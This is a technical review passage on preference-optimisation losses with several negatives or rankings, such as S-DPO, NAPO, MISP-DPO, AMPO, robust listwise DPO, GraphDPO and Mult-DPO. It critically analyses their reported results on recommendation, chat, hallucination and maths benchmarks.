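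The source of the preferred response may also matter. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) studies models that answer a request with a list of recommended titles, where several people had answered each request. In its DPO baseline, the model sampled eight lists and trained on the best against the worst. This raised the test score of a 4-billion-parameter model by 1.64 points over fine-tuning. When the preferred list instead combined the titles people had suggested, a smaller, 2-billion-parameter model scored 1.71 points below its fine-tuned version. The paper attributes this drop to the fact that the model would rarely write such lists itself. It may then learn to tell the two lists apart by their style and ignore which titles are better.

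Many comparisons change the source and the number of negatives together. In *Improving LLM-based Recommendation with Self-Hard Negatives from Intermediate Layers* (2026), the S-DPO baseline uses five random negatives, while the RosePO baseline uses one hard negative generated by the fine-tuned model. A difference in their results could come from the loss, the number of negatives or their difficulty.

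### Hard negatives and false negatives

Because S-DPO pushes hardest on the negatives with the highest implicit rewards, one false negative can take most of the gradient. Suppose a list has 16 negatives. Fifteen are random titles with implicit rewards 3 below the winner's, and one is a title the user would have enjoyed, with an implicit reward 1 above the winner's. S-DPO pushes each random title down by 0.011 and the false negative by 0.609, which is 78% of the total downward push. If the winner were instead compared with each negative separately, the false negative's share would be 51%.

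Longer random lists are also more likely to contain a false negative. If a user would enjoy 1% of the catalogue, a list of three random negatives includes at least one such title 3% of the time, and a list of 15 includes one 14% of the time. S-DPO weights all negatives equally at the start of training, so the damage comes later, if the false negative's implicit reward rises along with the winner's.

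Searching for hard negatives makes such collisions more common. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Multimodal Sequential Recommendations via Robust Direct Preference Optimization with Sparse MoE*, tested this on a conventional recommender for Amazon products. They trained it with pairwise DPO alongside the usual next-item loss and compared three ways of choosing the single negative. Taking the highest-scoring item the user had not chosen was only marginally better than taking a random item. Drawing at random from the 50 highest-scoring items worked best.

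Their explanation is that the highest-scoring item is often one the user would like but has not seen, and the strict rule keeps penalising it. Drawing from 50 items penalises each in only 2% of that user's updates. The loss is pairwise throughout, so the improvement over the strict rule comes only from how negatives are selected. This also suggests that random lists miss useful negatives. In a catalogue the size of LastFM's, with 4,606 artists, 15 random negatives include at least one of the 50 hardest only about 15% of the time.

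In chat data such as UltraFeedback, the second-best answer is often good. Huang and colleagues therefore go too far when they contrast chat with recommendation by describing rejected chat responses as strictly incorrect. Hard preference sampling (HPS), a chat method from Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), concentrates on these good but rejected answers. It treats a negative as hard when a reward model scores it close to the winner, whereas S-DPO's shares depend on the model being trained. At each step, HPS draws one negative with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. If the winner has a reward of 9 and the negatives have rewards of 8, 6 and 3, HPS trains against the one at 8 in 88% of steps.

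Zou and colleagues report that, on Anthropic's dialogue data, HPS widened the average reward margin between the best response and the closest negative by 89% over DPO and other methods. Rewards and overlap with reference answers were comparable across the methods. The HPS loss is designed to widen this margin, so a wider margin with similar rewards is weak evidence that the answers improved.

In mathematics, an automatic check can make hard negatives safer to train on. *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025) selects negatives using a verifier's score for how wrong they are and the model's confidence in them. It compares this method with DPO on negatives chosen at random from the same pool. The selected pairs also get weights between 0.5 and 2, so the comparison measures the combined effect of selection and weighting.

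### NAPO and borrowed negatives

Every extra negative normally requires the language model to compute another probability. *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation* avoids this by sharing negatives between users in the same training batch. Its method, NAPO, samples three random titles for each user and computes their log-probabilities. A small conventional recommender, SASRec, then finds users with similar histories, and NAPO reuses the log-probabilities of those users' negatives in each user's loss.

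NAPO also drops the reference policy and adds a margin γ by which the winner must lead. At β = 1, the value in the experiments, the loss for one user is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NAPO}}=\log\left(1+e^{\gamma}\sum_i\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_\theta(y_p\mid x)}\right)$$

Here x_i is the user's own prompt x for a sampled negative, and the other user's prompt for a borrowed one. Without a reference policy, the shares are unequal from the first step. A title with probability 0.2 gets 100 times the share of one with probability 0.002.

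The NAPO paper reports 33 negatives per user when it samples three, so each user borrows from ten others. These ten come from the fifteen other users in the batch, because the paper's setting lets each user borrow from 70% of them. The similarity filter is therefore loose, since it removes only the five least similar users from a small random batch.

Borrowed negatives also differ from ordinary ones because the model never scores them for the user who borrows them. If one user's list contains a horror film and a second user borrows it, the second user's loss contains the film's probability given the first user's history. This value raises the overall weight on the second user's winner, and at most it also helps lower the film's probability for the first user. Borrowing therefore breaks a condition of the DPO derivation, in which the partition function cancels only between responses to the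 same prompt. Plackett-Luce does not justify adding borrowed negatives to S-DPO, although the combination may still work.

The ablations show that it does. The table gives the hit ratio at 1, with Llama 2 7B as the base model.

| Method | Goodreads | LastFM |
|---|---|---|
| S-DPO, 3 negatives | 0.6661 | 0.6448 |
| S-DPO without the reference policy | 0.6727 | 0.6501 |
| S-DPO with borrowed negatives | 0.7408 | 0.6857 |
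| NAPO without borrowed negatives | 0.6727 | 0.6549 |
| NAPO with a fixed margin | 0.7241 | 0.6797 |
| NAPO | 0.7458 | 0.6961 |

With borrowing alone, S-DPO achieves 94% of NAPO's gain on Goodreads and 80% on LastFM. The gain is 4.1 points on LastFM and 7.5 points on Goodreads, where it equals about 45 of some 600 test cases, more than chance in the test set would explain. The team copied its main S-DPO figures for these datasets from the S-DPO paper, but its own runs without borrowing score about the same, so the set-ups seem to match. On Steam, a dataset of video games, NAPO scored 0.8220 and S-DPO 0.6703. NAPO also reduced the tendency to recommend popular items, relative to fine-tuning, by more than S-DPO did.

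Why borrowing works is less clear. A larger overall weight may be part of the reason. When the winner leads every negative by 3, the weight in S-DPO is 0.13 with three negatives and 0.62 with 33, so examples the model already gets right still have a large effect on training. A fixed margin also raises the weight, but it did not help when used without borrowing. The score on Goodreads was 0.6694 with the margin and 0.6727 without it. However, that margin was 1, which multiplies the sum over negatives by only 2.7, while borrowing multiplies it by about 11. S-DPO with a margin of log 11, or about 2.4, would be a better control because it would match that increase.

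Having more negatives is probably not the whole explanation. The team reports that NAPO with one sampled negative per user, which the team counts as 11 negatives, beat S-DPO with 15 negatives scored for the right user. Adding more negatives made NAPO's results fluctuate, while S-DPO's kept improving.

NAPO handles unreliable negatives by adjusting the margin. SASRec rates how well each negative suits the user on a scale from −1 to 1, and a low rating means high confidence that the item is a true negative. The margin grows when the average confidence in a batch is above its recent level and shrinks when it is below.

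This does little to protect a false negative. All the negatives in a batch share one margin, so a title that SASRec scores as a good match is still pushed down as much as before relative to the other negatives. The margin also changes very little. It starts at 1 with a sensitivity of 0.3, which keeps it between 0.7 and 1.3, and a batch whose confidence is 0.05 above the recent level raises it by only 1.5%. Yet NAPO scored 2.2 points higher on Goodreads and 1.6 points higher on LastFM with the moving margin than with a fixed one. Such a small adjustment seems unlikely to produce those gains, which may partly reflect variation between training runs.

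Multiplying each negative's term in the sum by its own confidence would address the problem directly. The team tested margins that vary by example, taken from another method, α-DPO, and these performed worse than fine-tuning on Goodreads. But those margins depend on the reference policy rather than SASRec's ratings, so the test provides little evidence about confidence weights.

### MISP-DPO and negative images

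Vision-language models answer questions about images and often describe things that are not there, which researchers call hallucination. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, try to reduce it with a method called MISP-DPO. They keep the preferred response fixed and vary the image. The loss is S-DPO's, but the list contains one matching image and three negative images, and an image's implicit reward is

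$$\hat r(m)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_p\mid x,m)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_p\mid x,m)}$$

Training therefore makes the response more probable with the right image than with the wrong ones, so the model has to use the image. Li and colleagues add an ordinary DPO loss on one pair of text responses. As with NAPO's borrowed negatives, the partition functions do not cancel, because the image is part of the prompt.

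The negatives come from COCO, a public collection of photographs. CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in a common space, encodes the prompt and each image. The method multiplies every entry of the image vector by every entry of the prompt vector, then subtracts the result for a candidate negative from the result for the matching image. It passes this difference to a sparse autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few active units and then reconstructs it. Li and colleagues use 128 units and hope that they correspond to features such as objects, colours and layout.

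A candidate scores highly if the autoencoder reconstructs its difference poorly and the difference strongly activates the units. The method picks the highest-scoring candidate first. For each later choice, it adds a bonus for activating different units from the images already chosen. Suppose the method has chosen one image, and two other candidates score 1.5 and 1.2. Their activations have cosine similarities of 0.95 and 0.2 to those of the first image. A bonus weight of 1 raises their scores to 1.55 and 2.0, so the method picks the second candidate.

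Li and colleagues call images hard negatives if the autoencoder reconstructs them poorly, but these images may not be hard for the model in training. Both parts of the score tend to grow as a candidate becomes less like the matching image. For a photograph of a fruit cake, the chosen negatives include other cakes and some sandwiches.

MISP-DPO's use of importance sampling is harder to justify. Importance sampling estimates a sum by drawing a few terms and dividing each by its probability of being drawn. If two negatives have shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and a sampler draws each half the time, weights of 1.6 and 0.4 give the right gradient on average. Correct weights would cancel the selection's preference for some images, and the selection would only make the estimate of the same gradient less noisy. But MISP-DPO picks the top three images by a fixed rule, so the other candidates are never drawn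 and the weights cannot make up for them. The method is easier to understand as choosing three images and training on them.

The next table compares choices of image negatives on three base models, LLaVA 1.5 7B, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and Qwen2.5-VL 3B. "Errors" is the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench in per cent (lower is better), and "Accuracy" is the share of correct answers on HallusionBench. The first row is ordinary DPO on text pairs, and the fourth row mixes two selected images with one altered by a diffusion model.

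| Image negatives | LLaVA, errors | LLaVA, accuracy | Qwen 7B, errors | Qwen 7B, accuracy | Qwen 3B, errors | Qwen 3B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.50 | 55.62 | 11.46 | 69.92 | 18.75 | 65.19 |
| Three random | 36.46 | 55.94 | 16.67 | 70.24 | 16.67 | 64.98 |
| Three most similar | not tested | not tested | 12.50 | 69.82 | 19.79 | 65.08 |
| Two selected, one altered | 33.33 | 52.57 | 12.50 | 69.50 | 14.58 | 65.19 |
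| Three selected | 32.29 | 57.52 | 11.46 | 71.24 | 13.54 | 65.51 |

The second and last rows use the same loss and the same number of negatives, so comparing them shows the effect of selection. Selected images do better in all six columns. Three random images do not consistently improve on text pairs alone, so the softmax loss on several images clearly helps only when the images are well chosen. The three most similar images do no better than random ones overall.

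Selected images beat random ones by small margins. The error rates in the table match whole counts out of 96 questions, so the difference is four answers on LLaVA, five on the larger Qwen and three on the smaller. On MMVP, a test of visual detail, the smaller Qwen scored higher with random images (74.25%) than with selected ones (72.00%).

Li and colleagues also varied the number of selected images. One or two gave worse results than three, and five reduced accuracy on HallusionBench. They attribute the drop to redundant or low-quality images, which is plausible because the method chooses its best candidates first. For the same reason, this test changes the quality of the negatives along with their number. Their comparison with mDPO, an earlier method with one negative image, doesn't isolate the number of negatives either, because mDPO ran with β = 0.1 and MISP-DPO with β = 0.5.

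### AMPO and choosing from 32 samples

Gupta and colleagues found that MPO, which trains on every response in the list, improved as the list grew from two responses to eight. A model can easily write dozens of responses to a prompt, but training on all of them takes a lot of compute, and many are near-copies, which add little to a softmax loss. Eight negatives with identical text have the same effect as one negative whose implicit reward is higher by log 8, or about 2.1.

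Active multi-preference optimisation (AMPO; Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2025) selects a few negatives from a larger pool. Llama 3 8B Instruct generates 32 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model scores them. The highest-scoring response becomes the winner. AMPO then chooses k negatives in one of three ways and trains with a top-1 softmax loss that has no reference policy.

The simplest version, Bottom-k, takes the k lowest-scoring responses. Coreset groups the responses into k clusters by meaning and takes the lowest-scoring response from each. Suppose the candidate negatives for a question are three refusals scored 0.10, 0.12 and 0.15, two answers with a wrong method scored 0.40 and 0.50, and two correct but clumsy answers scored 0.80 and 0.85. With k = 3, Bottom-k takes the three refusals. If the clusters match these groups, Coreset takes the responses scored 0.10,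 0.40 and 0.80, which covers more kinds of mistake but trains the model against a correct answer.

Opt-Select, the third version, chooses negatives so that every response in the pool, especially a low-scoring one, is close in meaning to some chosen negative. A response scoring 0.10 counts only twice as much as one scoring 0.80, so Opt-Select can also choose a negative close to a group of good answers.

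Gupta and colleagues present a proof that Opt-Select's choice of negatives maximises expected reward, but under their assumptions every choice allows the same maximum, so the proof gives no reason to prefer Opt-Select. They assume that suppressing a response also limits the probability of similar ones, but they exempt the top response from this limit. A policy can therefore give the top response a probability of one whichever negatives it suppresses. Coreset scored higher than Opt-Select on every test.

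| Negatives | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.4 | 28.4 | 26.9 | 7.93 |
| Worst response only (SimPO) | 47.6 | 44.7 | 34.6 | 7.51 |
| Bottom-k | 50.8 | 50.5 | 35.3 | 8.11 |
| Coreset | 52.4 | 52.1 | 39.4 | 8.12 |
| Opt-Select | 51.6 | 51.2 | 37.9 | 7.96 |

Coreset beats training on only the best and worst responses by 4.8 points on both the length-controlled rate and Arena-Hard. Switching from the worst response to Bottom-k, which changes both the number of negatives and the loss, accounts for 3.2 of the 4.8 points on the length-controlled rate but only 0.7 on Arena-Hard. Switching from Bottom-k to Coreset changes only how the negatives are selected, and accounts for the remaining 1.6 and 4.1 points, respectively.

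The 4.1-point gain on Arena-Hard is the best evidence for selection here. Tang and Feng's intervals for similar win rates extended about two points either side, so the gain is probably not due to chance in the choice of test prompts. Longer answers are also unlikely to explain it, because the raw and length-controlled rates differ by the same 0.3 points for both methods. The 1.6-point difference in the length-controlled rate could easily be due to chance. The first step is harder to interpret because Gupta and colleagues found tuning critical but do not describe how they tuned the SimPO baseline.

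Choosing better negatives can help even without a list loss. Huang and colleagues improved pairwise DPO by choosing the negative more carefully, and in Sohn's experiments on car photographs, searching for hard negatives closed most of the gap between using one negative and using many. Gupta and colleagues did not include a run that trains the winner against each of Coreset's negatives separately, which would show whether the softmax adds anything once the negatives are well chosen.

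## Noisy, tied and incomplete rankings

The Plackett-Luce model assumes that every ranking is a noisy draw from fixed rewards and has no ties, but real labels contain mistakes and equal scores, and leave some items unranked. The model also rests on Luce's axiom, which makes near-copies in the list a problem. Coreset keeps them out by taking one negative from each cluster.

### Duplicates and Debreu's objection

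Under Luce's axiom, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the other options do not affect the ratio between two items' chances of being chosen. The economist Gérard Debreu objected to it in a 1960 review of Luce's book. Suppose a listener equally likes two conductors' recordings of a Beethoven symphony, and picks a recording of a Debussy quartet over either one 60% of the time. With all three on offer, the axiom gives the Debussy a chance of 3/7, or 43%. Adding the second Beethoven recording would therefore make the listener more likely to choose Beethoven than Debussy, although their preference between the two pieces has not changed.

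The same happens with responses. If a prompt has one rejected response that is as good as the preferred one, adding an exact copy of it cuts the preferred response's chance of ranking first from 1/2 to 1/3, even though the judge's view has not changed.

In a small example, answers A and B are equally good, and each list contains A once and B twice. Half the judges rank A first, and the other half rank both copies of B above it. For each loss, the table gives A's lead over B in implicit reward after training on many such lists. The correct lead is zero.

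| Loss | Learned lead of A |
|---|---|
| One pair (best and worst) | 0 |
| Winner-against-each training | 0.69 |
| Top-1 softmax loss | 0.69 |
| All-pairs training | 0 |
| Full-ranking loss | −0.25 |

When a list contains response A and two copies of response B, the top-1 softmax loss overrates A by log 2, or by log n if there are n copies. Replacing the softmax with separate pairs of the winner against each other response leaves the same bias, because the label still records only the winner of a list containing copies. The full-ranking loss slightly underrates A because it treats B's two high places as independent successes.

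Even a small bias can matter when β is low. At β = 1, a lead of log 2 doubles A's probability relative to B's in the optimal policy. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the ratio by 1,024, although real training would stop well before the ratio changed that much.

Sampling every response from one model makes duplicates likely. If a model gives the same answer half the time, that answer appears at least twice in 69% of lists of four and 96% of lists of eight. Long chat answers seldom match word for word, but several may make the same points, and a judge may treat them as the same answer. UltraFeedback's original lists are less prone to this because their responses come from many models.

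The simplest remedy is to delete copies before training. Subtracting log n from the reward of each of n copies also works, since their combined weight then equals that of one response. Economists use a nested logit model, in which the judge first chooses a group of similar options and then one option within it. The Mallows-RMJ model that Tang and Feng use violates Luce's axiom, but it also lowers the best response's chance when a copy of another response is added to the list.

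### How much a wrong label matters

Judges also make mistakes. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) found that language models often change their preference between two items when the order is swapped. A ranking from such a judge partly reflects the order of the responses in its prompt.

The damage from a ranking error depends on the loss and on where in the ranking the error is. The next table compares the pushes on four responses under a wrong ranking with those under the correct one, when all four have equal implicit rewards, as at the start of training. A cosine similarity of 1 means the two sets of pushes have the same direction, and a negative value means the pushes under the wrong ranking work against the correct one.

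| Mistake in the ranking | One pair (best and worst) | Top-1 softmax | All pairs | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-best moved to first | 0.50 | −0.33 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Third-best moved to first | 0.50 | −0.33 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Worst moved to first | −0.50 | −0.33 | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| Second and third swapped | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Third and fourth swapped | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

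S-DPO depends entirely on the judge picking the right winner. If the judge puts the second-best response first, S-DPO treats the true best response like any other negative, while the gradient of the full-ranking loss barely changes direction. Mistakes in the order of the negatives have no effect on S-DPO, but swapping the last two responses substantially changes the direction of the full-ranking gradient. S-DPO therefore suits data with a clear winner and an unreliable order below it, while the full-ranking loss is safer when the top two responses are hard to separate.

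### Allowing for a wrong ranking

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, change the full-ranking loss to allow for mistakes. They imagine an adversary who can move a share ρ of the label's probability from the observed ranking to other rankings of the same responses. Training then minimises the worst average loss that the adversary can cause. The adversary does best by putting the whole share on the single ranking with the highest loss, which gives

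$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}}=(1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}(\text{observed order})+\rho\,\max_{\text{orders}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}$$

Finding the maximum seems to require checking all K! orders. In fact, the worst order always runs from the lowest implicit reward to the highest. To see why, write the loss for a given order as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat r_k+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{\hat r_j}$$

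The first sum is the same in every order. The second adds the logarithms of the totals that remain at each stage. When two neighbouring responses have the higher reward first, swapping them changes only the total that starts at the second of the two places. That total grows because it now includes the higher-reward response instead of the lower one, so the loss rises. Repeating such swaps until none is left puts the rewards in ascending order. This order therefore has the highest loss, and sorting the rewards once finds it without a search.

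For the rewards 1.0, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, the correct order has a loss of 1.942 and the reverse order has a loss of 4.942. With ρ = 0.05, the robust loss is 2.092.

The correction mainly keeps the model from fitting any label too closely. With two responses and ρ = 0.05, the robust loss is lowest when the preferred response leads by log 19, or 2.94, whereas the ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the lead grows. The method does not pick out suspect labels and discount them. If the model's order is the exact reverse of the label's, the label is already the worst case, so the correction is zero and a wrong label has its full effect.

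### Tests with corrupted rankings

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on UltraFeedback's lists of four responses after corrupting some of the rankings. "Near-tie" noise swaps the two neighbouring responses with the closest scores. "Top-rank" noise moves a lower-ranked response to first place. On held-out prompts, they measured Kendall's τ between the model's order and the clean order, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for no relation and −1 for a reversed order. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

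| Training rankings | Pairwise DPO | Full ranking | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Near-tie noise in 40% | 0.291 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| Near-tie noise in all | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Top-rank noise in 40% | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Top-rank noise in all | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

With ρ = 0.05, the robust loss beats the ordinary full-ranking loss in all four noisy settings, including on the 0.6-billion-parameter model. The gains range from 0.005 to 0.043, but both models do slightly worse on clean labels. With ρ = 0.10, the robust loss does worse than the ordinary one in seven of the eight noisy settings. These include three of the four where every training ranking is wrong, although the theory suggests that heavier noise should favour a larger ρ. The results have no error bars, so the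 smaller gains may be due to chance. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that ρ needs tuning.

On the larger model, training on the full ranking does better than pairwise DPO in every row. On the smaller one, the two are close except when every top rank is wrong, where the full ranking scores 0.119 and DPO 0.036. A wrong top rank gives DPO the wrong preferred response, but the full ranking may still have the other three responses in the right order. Two robust versions of pairwise DPO helped the larger model with near-tie noise but made it worse with top-rank noise. The metric, Kendall's τ, favours the full ranking because it counts the order of all four responses, while DPO trains on only two. It also measures how a model scores existing responses, which may not match the quality of the responses it generates.

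A second experiment did test the models' writing. During training, the current policy generated two or four responses per prompt and a reward model ranked them. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answers with the dataset's preferred responses. The figures are win rates in per cent, using the best ρ tested for each model.

| Model | 2 responses, ordinary | 4 responses, ordinary | 2 responses, robust | 4 responses, robust |
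|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 7.8 | 5.9 | 10.2 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 25.0 | 23.8 | 27.7 | 28.9 |

Without the correction, lists of four did slightly worse than pairs on both models. Wu and colleagues conclude that longer lists add noise along with information, and that the correction makes them useful. The percentages match whole counts out of 256 prompts, which would mean that the robust lists of four beat the robust pairs by one answer on the small model and three on the large one. With lists of four, the correction accounts for a difference of 12 or 13 answers. This difference is more promising, but choosing the best of several values of ρ on so few prompts probably inflates it.

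### Ties and GraphDPO

The full-ranking loss requires an order even among tied answers, such as those a program has marked only as right or wrong. If three of eight answers are right and all implicit rewards are equal, the loss pushes the right answers up by 0.88, 0.73 and 0.57. It pushes the five wrong ones by +0.37, +0.12, −0.22, −0.72 and −1.72. Two wrong answers go up only because the arbitrary order placed them ahead of other wrong answers. If seven of the eight are right, two right answers go down.

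GraphDPO, from Liu and colleagues at Amazon, replaces the ranking with a graph. An arrow runs from one response to another when the first is better, and tied responses have no arrow between them. Each response then competes only against those it beats:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{graph}}=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}\log\frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{e^{\hat r_i}+\sum_{j\,\text{worse than}\,i}e^{\hat r_j}}$$

The sum covers the M responses that beat at least one other response. In the example with three right answers, GraphDPO pushes each right answer up by 0.83 and each wrong one down by 0.50, before dividing by M.

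The same formula works with more than two levels. In one programming problem from the paper, two programs pass all the tests, three pass 60% and three pass none. The loss compares each top program with the six below it, and each middle program with the bottom three. The starting pushes are +0.86 for the top group, +0.46 for the middle and −1.04 for the bottom, again before dividing by M. Programs that pass the same share of tests also count as tied, even if they pass different ones, because there is no good reason to prefer either.

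When answers are labelled right or wrong, GraphDPO is the S-DPO loss applied to each right answer in turn, with all the wrong answers as negatives. The GSM8K and MATH results therefore test S-DPO with several winners. The next table gives accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations over several runs. SWEPO is a weighted relative of MPO, and the last row shows results with a verified solution added to each list.

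| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 85.59 ± 0.30 | 84.00 ± 0.28 | 68.67 ± 1.18 |
| DPO, one pair | 87.05 ± 0.78 | 82.70 ± 0.42 | 68.35 ± 1.06 |
| "PRO", full ranking | 88.82 ± 0.16 | 82.30 ± 1.84 | 68.84 ± 0.37 |
| LiPO | 89.65 ± 0.59 | 85.40 ± 0.28 | 68.96 ± 0.51 |
| MPO | 89.98 ± 0.35 | 84.50 ± 0.42 | 67.72 ± 0.73 |
| SWEPO | 91.29 ± 0.11 | 85.00 ± 0.85 | 67.38 ± 1.44 |
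| GraphDPO | 92.42 ± 0.33 | 87.40 ± 0.20 | 72.93 ± 0.72 |
| GraphDPO with a verified solution | 92.75 ± 0.09 | 88.87 ± 0.61 | 73.76 ± 0.19 |

GraphDPO leads on all three tests. The standard deviations measure variation between training runs but not variation from the choice of test problems. On MATH-500, its lead of 2.0 points over LiPO without the verified solutions amounts to ten of the 500 problems. The leads of 2.8 points on GSM8K and 4.0 on APPS are more reliable.

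### Where GraphDPO's gain comes from

The GraphDPO paper attributes much of the gain to not ranking tied answers, and one of its smaller experiments supports this. With two answers per prompt, GraphDPO and the full-ranking loss differ only when both answers are right or both are wrong. GraphDPO then skips the prompt, while the ranking loss picks an order. GraphDPO scored 88.8% on GSM8K in this experiment and the ranking loss 86.7%. That gap of 2.1 points is over half the 3.7-point gap with eight answers. Both figures come from a single training run.

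With two answers, GraphDPO is also pairwise DPO on untied pairs. It scores 88.8%, compared with 87.05% for the DPO baseline, which used a pair chosen from eight answers. Skipping ties would probably have improved the baseline too, in which case less of GraphDPO's lead is due to the longer list.

Sampling more answers also makes more prompts usable, because a usable prompt needs at least one right and one wrong answer. The starting model solves 81% of GSM8K problems. If all problems were equally hard, 31% of prompts would be usable with two answers, 57% with four and 82% with eight. GraphDPO's accuracy rose from 88.8% with two answers to 92.0% with four and 92.4% with eight. Part of this rise must come from training on more problems. A pairwise method could also train on more problems by sampling until it has one right and one wrong answer for each.

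Ties do not explain GraphDPO's lead over LiPO or MPO, because LiPO, as originally defined, includes only pairs with different labels, and MPO separates right answers from wrong ones without ordering either group. MPO requires only that some right answer rank first, while GraphDPO requires every right answer to rank above the wrong ones. GraphDPO leads MPO by 2.4 points on GSM8K and 2.9 on MATH-500, which suggests that the stronger requirement helps.

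The MATH-500 scores may also depend on whether the model finishes its answers within a token limit. The starting model is built for long reasoning but scored only 32.8%, and training limited each answer to 2,000 tokens. If the test used the same limit, the model probably ran out of tokens on many problems, and some of the later gains would come from learning to finish sooner. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.05 on GSM8K, 0.002 on MATH and 0.5 on APPS, but don't explain how they chose it for the baselines.

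The paper argues that deeper graphs help more on APPS. Accuracy rose over the starting model by 16.8 points on prompts the paper describes as having two levels, 25.9 on those with three and 36.2 on those with at least four. These groups are not comparable. The paper also reports that only 47% of the 400 prompts had two or more levels, so the "two-level" group of 329 must include about 212 prompts on which all eight programs scored the same. Many of those may have been too easy or too hard for training to make a difference. The group with at least four levels has only 13 prompts, and the paper gives no matching breakdown for the other methods.

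### Several winners in no order

Recommendation data often include several preferred items per user. A reader may like five books without ranking them, and all five should come above the books the reader ignored. S-DPO can use only one of the five at a time.

The exact Plackett-Luce probability is a sum over every order of the winners. Suppose a reader liked books A and B, whose exponentiated rewards are 3 and 1, and the exponentiated rewards of the negatives total 2. Either A comes first and B second, with probability 3/6 × 1/3, or B comes first and A second, with probability 1/6 × 3/5. The sum is about 0.267. With k winners, there are k! products to add. A shorter formula from Zhu and colleagues has 2^k terms, which is still about a billion for thirty books.

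Their method, Mult-DPO, replaces this probability with a simpler one. It imagines k draws from the whole list, putting each item back after it is drawn, and asks how likely it is that each liked item comes up exactly once. In the example this is 2 × 3/6 × 1/6 = 0.167. The result is never higher than the exact probability, because putting items back allows the same winner to come up twice. For a set P of k winners, and leaving out a constant, the loss is

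$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mult-DPO}}=-\sum_{i\in P}\hat r(x,y_i)+k\log\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{\hat r(x,y_j)}$$

This approximate loss is k times the InfoNCA cross-entropy with a target of 1/k for each winner. Zhu and colleagues prove that it exceeds the exact loss by at most (k − 1) log(1 + A/B), where A and B are the total exponentiated rewards of the winners and the negatives. The approximation is therefore close when the negatives' rewards are high relative to the winners', and can be poor when the winners' rewards are much higher.

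The exact loss may be less costly than Zhu and colleagues suggest. Their derivation of the shorter formula passes through a single integral. With w_i for the exponentiated reward of winner i, a change of variable turns it into

$$P(\text{all winners above all negatives})=\int_0^1\prod_{i\in P}\big(1-v^{\,w_i/B}\big)\,dv$$

A computer can approximate this from a modest number of values of v. The computation grows in proportion to k, but it is very small compared with running a language model on every item.

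The approximation changes how the loss treats the winners. The next table gives the pushes for two winners, with implicit rewards of 2 and 0, and two negatives, both with implicit rewards of 0. GraphDPO's pushes are summed over the winners.

| Loss | Winner at 2 | Winner at 0 | Each negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Plackett-Luce | +0.10 | +0.65 | −0.37 |
| GraphDPO | +0.21 | +0.67 | −0.44 |
| Mult-DPO | −0.42 | +0.81 | −0.19 |
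| MPO | +0.17 | +0.02 | −0.10 |

Mult-DPO pushes the stronger winner down because its target gives all winners the same probability. The exact loss keeps raising both winners, and GraphDPO nearly matches it here. MPO gives almost no weight to the weaker winner. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method fits best when the winners are interchangeable. Equal targets are wrong if the reader liked one book much more than another.

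### Mult-DPO against S-DPO

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on Goodreads, on a larger version of MovieLens, and on Reddit conversations in which several people had recommended films or other items. They tested rankings of the entire catalogue, which the original S-DPO experiments did not do. They chose β separately for each preference method. The table gives the normalised DCG of the top five items, with standard errors of 0.002 to 0.0035. "All winner-negative pairs" sums the pairwise DPO losses over every pairing of a liked item with a negative. BIGRec is a fine-tuned recommender without preference training.

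| Method | Goodreads, 0.5B | MovieLens, 0.5B | Reddit, 0.5B | Goodreads, 3B | MovieLens, 3B | Reddit, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIGRec | 0.0776 | 0.0657 | 0.1043 | 0.1109 | 0.0747 | 0.1228 |
| DPO, one pair | 0.0389 | 0.0426 | 0.0816 | 0.0870 | 0.0559 | 0.0915 |
| S-DPO | 0.0762 | 0.0592 | 0.0931 | 0.1181 | 0.0631 | 0.1043 |
| All winner-negative pairs | 0.0862 | 0.0622 | 0.0963 | 0.1252 | 0.0672 | 0.1147 |
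| Mult-DPO | 0.0947 | 0.0650 | 0.1097 | 0.1288 | 0.0751 | 0.1369 |

S-DPO beats one-pair DPO in every column, which agrees with the earlier recommendation results. Mult-DPO beats S-DPO by 9% to 31%. Training on separate pairs also beats S-DPO in every column when the pairs include all the winners. Much of Mult-DPO's gain therefore comes from using more of the data. Mult-DPO's lead over the separate pairs is larger than the errors would explain on Reddit, but small enough to be chance on Goodreads with the 3B model and on MovieLens with the 0.5B model.

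BIGRec, in the first row, scores higher than S-DPO in five of the six columns and ties with Mult-DPO on MovieLens on this measure. These results are a reason for caution about preference training in general, although Mult-DPO does better than BIGRec on MovieLens for longer recommendation lists.

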